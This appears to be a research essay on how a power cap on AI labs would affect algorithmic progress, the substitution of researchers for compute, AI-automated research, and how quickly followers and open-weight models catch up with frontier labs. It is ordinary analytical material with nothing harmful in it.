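If this is right, growing compute can produce measured algorithmic progress even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a lab uses the same modern Transformer every year and increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. Measured against an LSTM, its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise 63% a year. If its compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the apparent gain would be about 12%, and if its compute didn't grow, there would be none. Measured against an older Transformer, the lab makes no algorithmic progress in any of these cases.

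Some of what analysts record as algorithmic progress would therefore stop when compute stopped growing. The earlier estimates for a capped lab assumed that its algorithms would still improve 3× a year. If part of that 3× depends on training runs growing, the lab would progress more slowly than estimated, even if its researchers did as well as before.

A freeze could also make new ideas harder to recognise. Suppose a training method becomes 26% more efficient, relative to the current one, with every tenfold increase in compute, and breaks even at ten times the compute of the lab's largest run. In the lab's largest run, the method would get 21% less out of each operation, so sensible researchers would drop it. Similarly, the 2020 advice about model size was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models. The MIT team lists energy constraints among the limits that "may substantially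 slow AI algorithmic progress".

But a frontier lab under a cap can still train models as large as its present ones, so it would miss only the ideas that need larger models to work. Large gains at scale don't always require large experiments. The Transformer has the biggest scale-dependent gain in the study, yet it was one of the less compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and it already beat the LSTM in small runs.

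The 88% figure is also uncertain. The team fitted its lines to training runs starting at 10¹⁶ operations and extended them to 1.3 × 10²², a million times more, so a small error in slope would cause a large error in the result. When the team varied the difference in slope by 25% in each direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. However, few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

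The team's lines imply that Transformers were 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the intermediate scale of 2017's training runs. One earlier study put the gain at 60×, and another at 20× to 50× for runs of around 10¹⁹ operations. Both estimates are lower, but close enough to give some support to the view that the advantage grew with scale.

The reconstruction still falls short of the original 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements might explain the rest. There may also be nothing missing, since one critic argues that the 22,000× figure is about ten times too high.

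Another limitation for a lab short of power is that the study counts operations instead of joules. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations in a Transformer, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so the study doesn't count it as an efficiency gain. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. One estimate is that the move to reasoning was equivalent to using 10× the training compute, though these models need much more computation to answer each question.

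### Whether researchers can replace compute

Researchers can learn as much from a few well-designed experiments as from many careless ones, so a lab with too little compute might compensate with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far researchers can substitute for compute, using data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

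Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and compute per employee rose steeply. It would have stayed about the same if the labs had needed compute and researchers in fixed proportions. The rise gives a σ of 2.58, which corresponds to the top row of the table above, where redirection works best.

The result is very different if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than a certain number of operations. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even as computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

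Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't affect the estimates if the true one never changed, but they had no way to check this. In the second version, the same compute series is also on both sides of the equation, so the nearly perfect fit is less impressive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results, though this would be expensive.

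A power freeze stops the growth of both a lab's experimental compute and its largest models. The lab can therefore run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and under the second estimate its algorithms would keep improving at the old pace. The bottom row of the table would apply only if the lab had to run its experiments at the scale of an uncapped rival, for example to keep up with methods that work only in larger models.

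### Algorithms for small runs

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what scale-dependence could mean. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of a lab's algorithms, and suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* at 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. A lab with frozen power would eventually reach this point, after which no amount of research would increase its capability.

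They then suggest a more hopeful reading of the same history, in which labs developed algorithms that favour large runs because their runs were growing. A lab that expects four times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that help only at this year's size. If compute were constrained for a long time, labs might instead find algorithms that "made ever better use of 'small' training runs", as academic researchers already do to some extent.

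This is induced innovation applied to the scale of training. It is plausible but has very little evidence behind it, because no frontier lab has spent years at a fixed scale. DeepSeek's use of Muon is an encouraging example, since that training method began in a contest for small models. The MIT experiments are less encouraging, since the post-2017 improvements that work equally well in small runs added up to only a modest gain. But hardly anyone at the large labs was trying to improve small runs, so that result may be a poor guide to what those labs could achieve.

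A lab that expected the cap to end soon would rather prepare for the larger runs it could do afterward. Even under a long cap, switching to methods suited to small runs would probably slow a lab's progress in other areas, as the shift to saving energy may have done in American industry in the 1970s.

### AI researchers use electricity too

AI models already do part of the research at leading labs. If they choose experiments better than people do, a capped lab could learn more from the compute it has. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether they do on eight AI research problems. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the paper compared each model with the best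 human attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. Among leading models, this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Choosing experiments better works like adding compute, so it would help even if researchers and compute had to be used in fixed proportions, whereas adding researchers alone would not. At the growth rates used above, a factor of 2.3 would make up for about 13 months of frozen power. However, labs without a cap can use the same models, so AI researchers would help a capped lab keep improving but not necessarily keep up with those labs.

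It isn't clear that the advantage carries over to a large lab. The problems were chosen to give quick feedback and clear scores, which makes them easier than much real research. Finishing in half the time on one chip does save half of that chip's electricity, but the experiments ran one at a time. A lab that runs thousands at once can't learn from each result before starting the next. The models have also become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final scores, regardless of how much chip time they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

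To make up for lost power, a lab would also need new methods, and AI models did badly when asked to invent one in an October 2026 test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, which would be a poor use of a capped lab's electricity.

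Models are also weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The proposals were about safety, so the result may not apply to efficiency research, but choosing poor projects would waste experiments in either field.

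AI models that do research also draw on the same power supply. Jaffe and Sherburn's measure leaves out the computation the model uses to think. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so cutting 40 hours of chip time by a factor of 2.3 saves up to about 16 kilowatt-hours. The model would use up that saving after writing 57 million tokens at one joule per token, or fewer than 6 million at ten joules per token.

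Labs use far more of these tokens than they used to. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it may no longer be small. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens per OpenAI researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Under a cap, electricity used to generate these tokens can't be used for experiments, training runs or serving customers.

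Spending more on AI agents that do research also seems to bring rapidly diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, including the cost of chips for experiments. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better set-up might have kept them improving for longer.

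## Whether efficiency gains help others catch up

A lab that learns to do more with the same amount of electricity may publish the method or keep it secret, and an engineer who changes jobs may take it to a competitor. Even if every developer learns the method at the same time, smaller ones won't necessarily catch up, because the largest labs will use it too.

### The access effect and the performance effect

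In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) distinguished two effects of methods that let systems learn from less data. If *f*(*d*) is a system's performance with an amount of data *d*, a better method gives *f*(*a* × *d*), where *a* is greater than one. A developer can then reach the old performance with less data (the access effect) or get better performance from the same data (the performance effect).

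Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same idea to money spent on training compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model has a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a system with some new capability. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can build it, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large investor can do things the other two can't, so the capability has spread to all three but their order hasn't changed.

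Efficiency gains help other developers catch up only where better performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the compute has almost nothing left to gain. Tucker and colleagues point out that in a winner-take-all market, a gain that everyone shares leaves the ranking unchanged, so the leader keeps the customers.

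*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether others catch up can depend entirely on how one measures capability. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget that benefits only from better chips and methods. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" otherwise. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, but one without a ceiling is meek only if it grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

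They illustrate this with METR's data on task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and that the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published constants give:

| | Four years after GPT-4 | Eight years after GPT-4 |
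|---|---|---|
| Frontier time horizon | 11 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Fixed-budget time horizon | 1.3 hours | 18 hours |
| Frontier success rate on one-hour tasks | 89% | almost 100% |
| Fixed-budget success rate on one-hour tasks | 56% | 92% |

The gap in success rates falls from 33 points to about 7, while the gap in time horizons grows more than a hundredfold. These numbers are illustrative, but the two gaps would also move in opposite directions with other growth rates. The risk that a model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure depends on a fixed threshold of capability, and the access effect will eventually bring small developers over it. A lab that sells agents able to work alone for weeks can stay ahead as long as it keeps outspending the others.

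### A follower with one-thirtieth of the compute

Suppose a follower trains its models with one-thirtieth of a frontier lab's compute, which is roughly realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimates for two American models from mid-2025 are 11 times as large for GPT-5 and 86 times as large for Grok 4, though it marks both estimates as speculative.

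Assume that capability depends only on effective compute, that both labs' training compute grows 4.5× a year, and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year for both. The follower's effective compute then grows 13.5× a year. It reaches the frontier lab's present level once it has grown thirtyfold:

delay = ln 30 ÷ ln 13.5 = 3.40 ÷ 2.60 = 1.31 years, or about 16 months

If the frontier lab discovers every improvement and keeps each one secret for a year, the follower always works with last year's methods, which are a third as efficient. It has to make up a factor of 90 instead of 30:

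delay = ln 90 ÷ ln 13.5 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months

A year of secrecy adds only five months, because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

Now suppose the frontier lab's physical compute stops growing while the follower's continues. The frontier lab's effective compute grows only 3× a year, so it reaches each new capability later. If it reaches one *s* years after the freeze, the follower's delay is:

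delay = (ln 30 + *s* × ln 3) ÷ ln 13.5 − *s*

This falls by about seven months with each year of the freeze. The table gives the delays in months.

| | Capability the frontier lab has when the freeze starts | One it reaches a year later | One it reaches two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs' compute grows, methods shared | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Both labs' compute grows, methods secret for a year | 21 | 21 | 21 |
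| Only the follower's compute grows, methods shared | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Only the follower's compute grows, methods secret for a year | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| Neither lab's compute grows, methods shared | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Neither lab's compute grows, methods secret for a year | 49 | 49 | 49 |

A lab under a power cap could still replace its chips. If that let its compute grow 1.4× a year, the delays in the third row would be 16, 10 and 5 months.

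The last two rows describe a freeze on the whole industry. The follower has the same share of compute as before, but its delay more than doubles because the entire thirtyfold gain now has to come from better methods. A year of secrecy also delays it by a full year. Whether a cap helps followers catch up therefore depends a great deal on whom it covers. New York's moratorium exempts sites of up to 50 megawatts, so a national rule with the same exemption would be closer to the third row than the fifth.

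When the gap narrows, it can be hard to tell whether the follower has learned something or the leader has slowed down. If secret methods become public, the gap falls from 21 months to 16, and the follower reaches each capability five months sooner. If the leader's compute stops growing, the gap shrinks by more than five months within a year, but the follower reaches each capability on the same date as it would have otherwise. To distinguish the two cases, one has to look at when followers reach a fixed level of capability.

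The same arithmetic limits how much faster research could help followers. If a cap raised algorithmic progress from 3× to 4× a year, and every improvement spread immediately, the follower would reach the frontier lab's starting level after 14 months instead of 16. A follower on a fixed budget depends much more on better methods and chips. At the rates Fogelson and colleagues use, its effective compute grows 3.8× a year, so it would need 31 months to reach that level. The delay would lengthen by about ten months for each year the frontier lab kept expanding.

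### What it takes to copy a gain

In practice, some ways of saving electricity are much easier to copy than others. The example simplifies this by having methods either spread at once or stay secret for exactly a year.

| What a follower needs | Ways of saving electricity |
|---|---|
| A good paper | Mixtures of experts, compressed attention memory, caching, slower clocks |
| Code and engineering skill | 8-bit training, overlapping communication with calculation, recovery from failures, better scheduling |
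| Money for equipment on general sale | Newer chips, liquid cooling, direct-current power, software that shares power between racks |
| Its own chip designers | Chips made to fit one company's models |
| A very large site or many customers | Large batches, very large sparse models, training methods that work better in larger runs |

Mixtures of experts help others catch up the most, because a competent team can build one from a published description. Such ideas can spread quickly, as the training method Muon did when it passed from a small-model contest to Moonshot and then to DeepSeek. Running chips at lower clock speeds is even easier to copy, but it doesn't help a developer that has no reason to do it, and followers are usually short of money rather than power.

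A paper can explain the principle of 8-bit training, but DeepSeek needed special workarounds to make it accurate enough. Engineers who have done this know which shortcuts ruin a training run, and papers rarely list them all. Once somebody releases working code, other developers no longer need that knowledge. For example, they can install vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, without understanding how it manages memory. According to Jin and colleagues, its memory management lets the same machines do two to four times as much work at a similar speed for each user.

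Companies with enough money can buy newer chips rather than copy them, though sales to China also require an export licence. Companies can also buy cooling equipment, but they may have to rebuild their sites to use it, which is probably one reason the average data centre still has several times Google's energy overhead.

Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips. Pilz and colleagues think these companies' own teams probably get the chips earlier and pay less for them than outside customers do. A company trying to catch up can sometimes rent such a chip, but it can't have one designed around its own models.

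Batching is widely known, but it favors services with many customers, because a service can process 2,000 requests together only if it has 2,000 requests. Similarly, a follower can copy the design of a large mixture-of-experts model from a paper and save computation in training, but it can serve the model efficiently only if it has many chips and enough customers to keep them busy.

If a power cap speeds up suppliers' research on chips and cooling, followers will benefit by buying the improved products, and the suppliers will want to sell to as many buyers as possible.

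### Why gains might spread

Labs that are behind can download an efficient model instead of reproducing the method used to make it. When DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model's weights, anyone with enough machines gets the efficient design and the benefit of all the computation used to train it. Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight releases with versions that other developers had trained further for particular tasks. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the biggest improvements among small models. They also found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates.

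Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much progress developers share. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided each score into parts explained by the model's training compute, release date and developer, plus an unexplained remainder. Models from the last nine months of that period needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than models from the first year, regardless of developer.

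That is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the threefold gain in the example. But the estimates show no improvement after mid-2024, so they are a poor guide to how steadily methods spread.

Employees who change companies also take methods with them. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that frontier labs had stopped publishing even basic details of their models, and thought that improvements now spread mainly through these moves. They did not measure this, and I know of no later study that has. Their view is still plausible, because a researcher who has watched twenty variants fail can save a new employer from trying them.

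A power cap might also change which methods others can copy. If a lab kept at its current size worked on better methods for runs of that size, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest it might, smaller developers could use them sooner. In the example, the follower's runs would reach that size in two years and three months, and any method that works equally well at every scale would help it immediately.

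### Why gains might stay where they are

OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 and said almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. A cap would probably make labs more secretive. A lab that can outbuild its rivals loses little if they learn one of its methods, but a lab that can't expand may only be able to stay ahead through better methods.

Mertens and colleagues found that small developers would have needed 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. They also found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold, with company-specific advantages contributing about as much as shared progress.

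The study's "secret sauce" includes good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so some of these advantages may come from distillation rather than secret methods. The study estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, are about 10 and 9 times as efficient as a small developer, but the estimates are so imprecise that either company could have no advantage. The compute figures for their models are outsiders' guesses, and the study leaves out reasoning models.

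Its result for the frontier is firmer. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models, and the largest training runs grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. The finding held up when Mertens and colleagues dropped the models whose compute they had taken from those guesses. If that is still true, the leading labs' main advantage is compute, which a follower can't copy from a paper, and a power cap would stop those labs from adding more.

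Some efficiency gains depend on several components that a company designs together. In their June 2026 essay *Just a wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching a given score about a hundredfold. The same scaffold could help one model and hurt another. Anthropic's Claude models did exceptionally well in the company's own scaffold, Claude Code.

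Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train its models inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit the models, while no outsider can change both. They call this speculation, and they can't show from their data that it has happened. The Claude Code scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026. If the models and the scaffold depend on each other, a rival would have gained little from having the scaffold alone. The same reasoning applies to models and chips at a company that designs both.

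Serving many customers brings further advantages. Tucker and colleagues note that an improvement of a few percent is worth more to a company with more users. Suppose two labs halve the computation needed for each answer, and demand stays the same. A lab that uses half its compute to serve customers can then put 50% more compute into research and training, while a follower that uses a tenth can put in less than 6% more. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, and predicts that this will be the first clear technical area where they dominate open-weight models.

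Finally, some methods work better at scale. If a method becomes 26% more efficient with each tenfold increase in compute, a frontier lab gets 1.4 times as much from it as a follower with a thirtieth of the compute. A lab under a cap would keep this advantage, but the advantage would stop growing, and a follower that kept adding compute would gradually acquire it too.

Fogelson and colleagues argue that proprietary gains only delay others from catching up. As long as some progress is shared, a developer on a fixed budget still converges with the frontier on any measure that has a ceiling. The mathematics is correct, but if only a small part of progress spreads, convergence could take longer than anyone plans for.

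### How far behind open-weight models are

The most common evidence on catching up is the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Researchers usually take the best open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time.

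Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index and uses it to compare open-weight and closed models for every day from January to May 2026. Because the scores are uncertain, it counts an open-weight model as having matched a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, as measured by METR. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* averages the lag over 18 benchmarks.

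Two estimates concern cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | One general index, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher |
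| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page of charts based on another Artificial Analysis index, put DeepSeek-V3 almost ten months behind when it came out. SemiAnalysis, which chose a new set of benchmarks for each period, scored the same model nearly level with GPT-4o, then seven months old. The date in Dborin's title comes from extending the trend on a single index until the gap disappeared. On that date, Raschka's measure still showed a gap of three months.

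The true gap is probably larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that closed labs don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged in 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

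These lags are much shorter than the 16 months in the example. For a follower with a thirtieth of the compute to be only four months behind, its effective compute would have to grow 27,000-fold (30³) a year, which is implausible. MIRI's estimate that catch-up efficiency improves 60× a year would give a delay of seven months. So followers must have some help that the example leaves out. They know which approaches have worked, and they may train on the leaders' outputs. Some leaders also used their compute inefficiently or for other things. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, though it came out less than seven months later and used perhaps 1/86 of the training compute.

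A short lag can't show that efficiency research caused the catching up, because distillation, bigger budgets and training aimed at public tests would also shorten it. The lag would also shrink if the leading labs held back their newest models, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly discussing in late 2026. Release dates alone can change it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind a month later, though nobody's efficiency had changed.

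A better test would track how much compute independent developers need to reach a fixed level of capability, and leave out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to do this well.

### Cheaper training and cheaper inference

Cheaper training lets more organisations build a model of a given capability, while cheaper inference mostly lets more people use models that somebody else has built. A power cap could produce either, and a government that wants to keep track of dangerous models would have to respond to each differently. It would have more training runs to watch if more organisations built models, but may still have only a few companies to regulate if more people used existing models through their developers' services. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company can refuse or monitor requests to its own service,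 but can't take back weights it has released.

The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite. Much of that drop came from better chips and competition. Tadepalli uses a figure of 3.2× a year for gains in inference efficiency. That figure leaves out cheaper hardware, but it has a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8× and covers only two benchmarks and a small number of open models. On central estimates, inference and training seem to have become more efficient at about the same pace.

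A cap would probably lead labs to focus on inference efficiency at first. A lab that serves customers from a fixed power supply can sell more answers as soon as each one takes less electricity, while a better training method helps only with the next model. Most of the methods in the previous table that a follower could adopt within weeks, such as caching and better serving software, also save electricity during inference. They would help a small company offer an existing open-weight model cheaply, but would be little help in training a new one.

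Efficiency gains that help people use models are becoming harder to separate from those that help people develop them. Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, artificial training data and research by AI agents. With open weights, a user can download a model and train it for a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. That user becomes a developer of sorts, even if the methods for training large models from scratch haven't improved.
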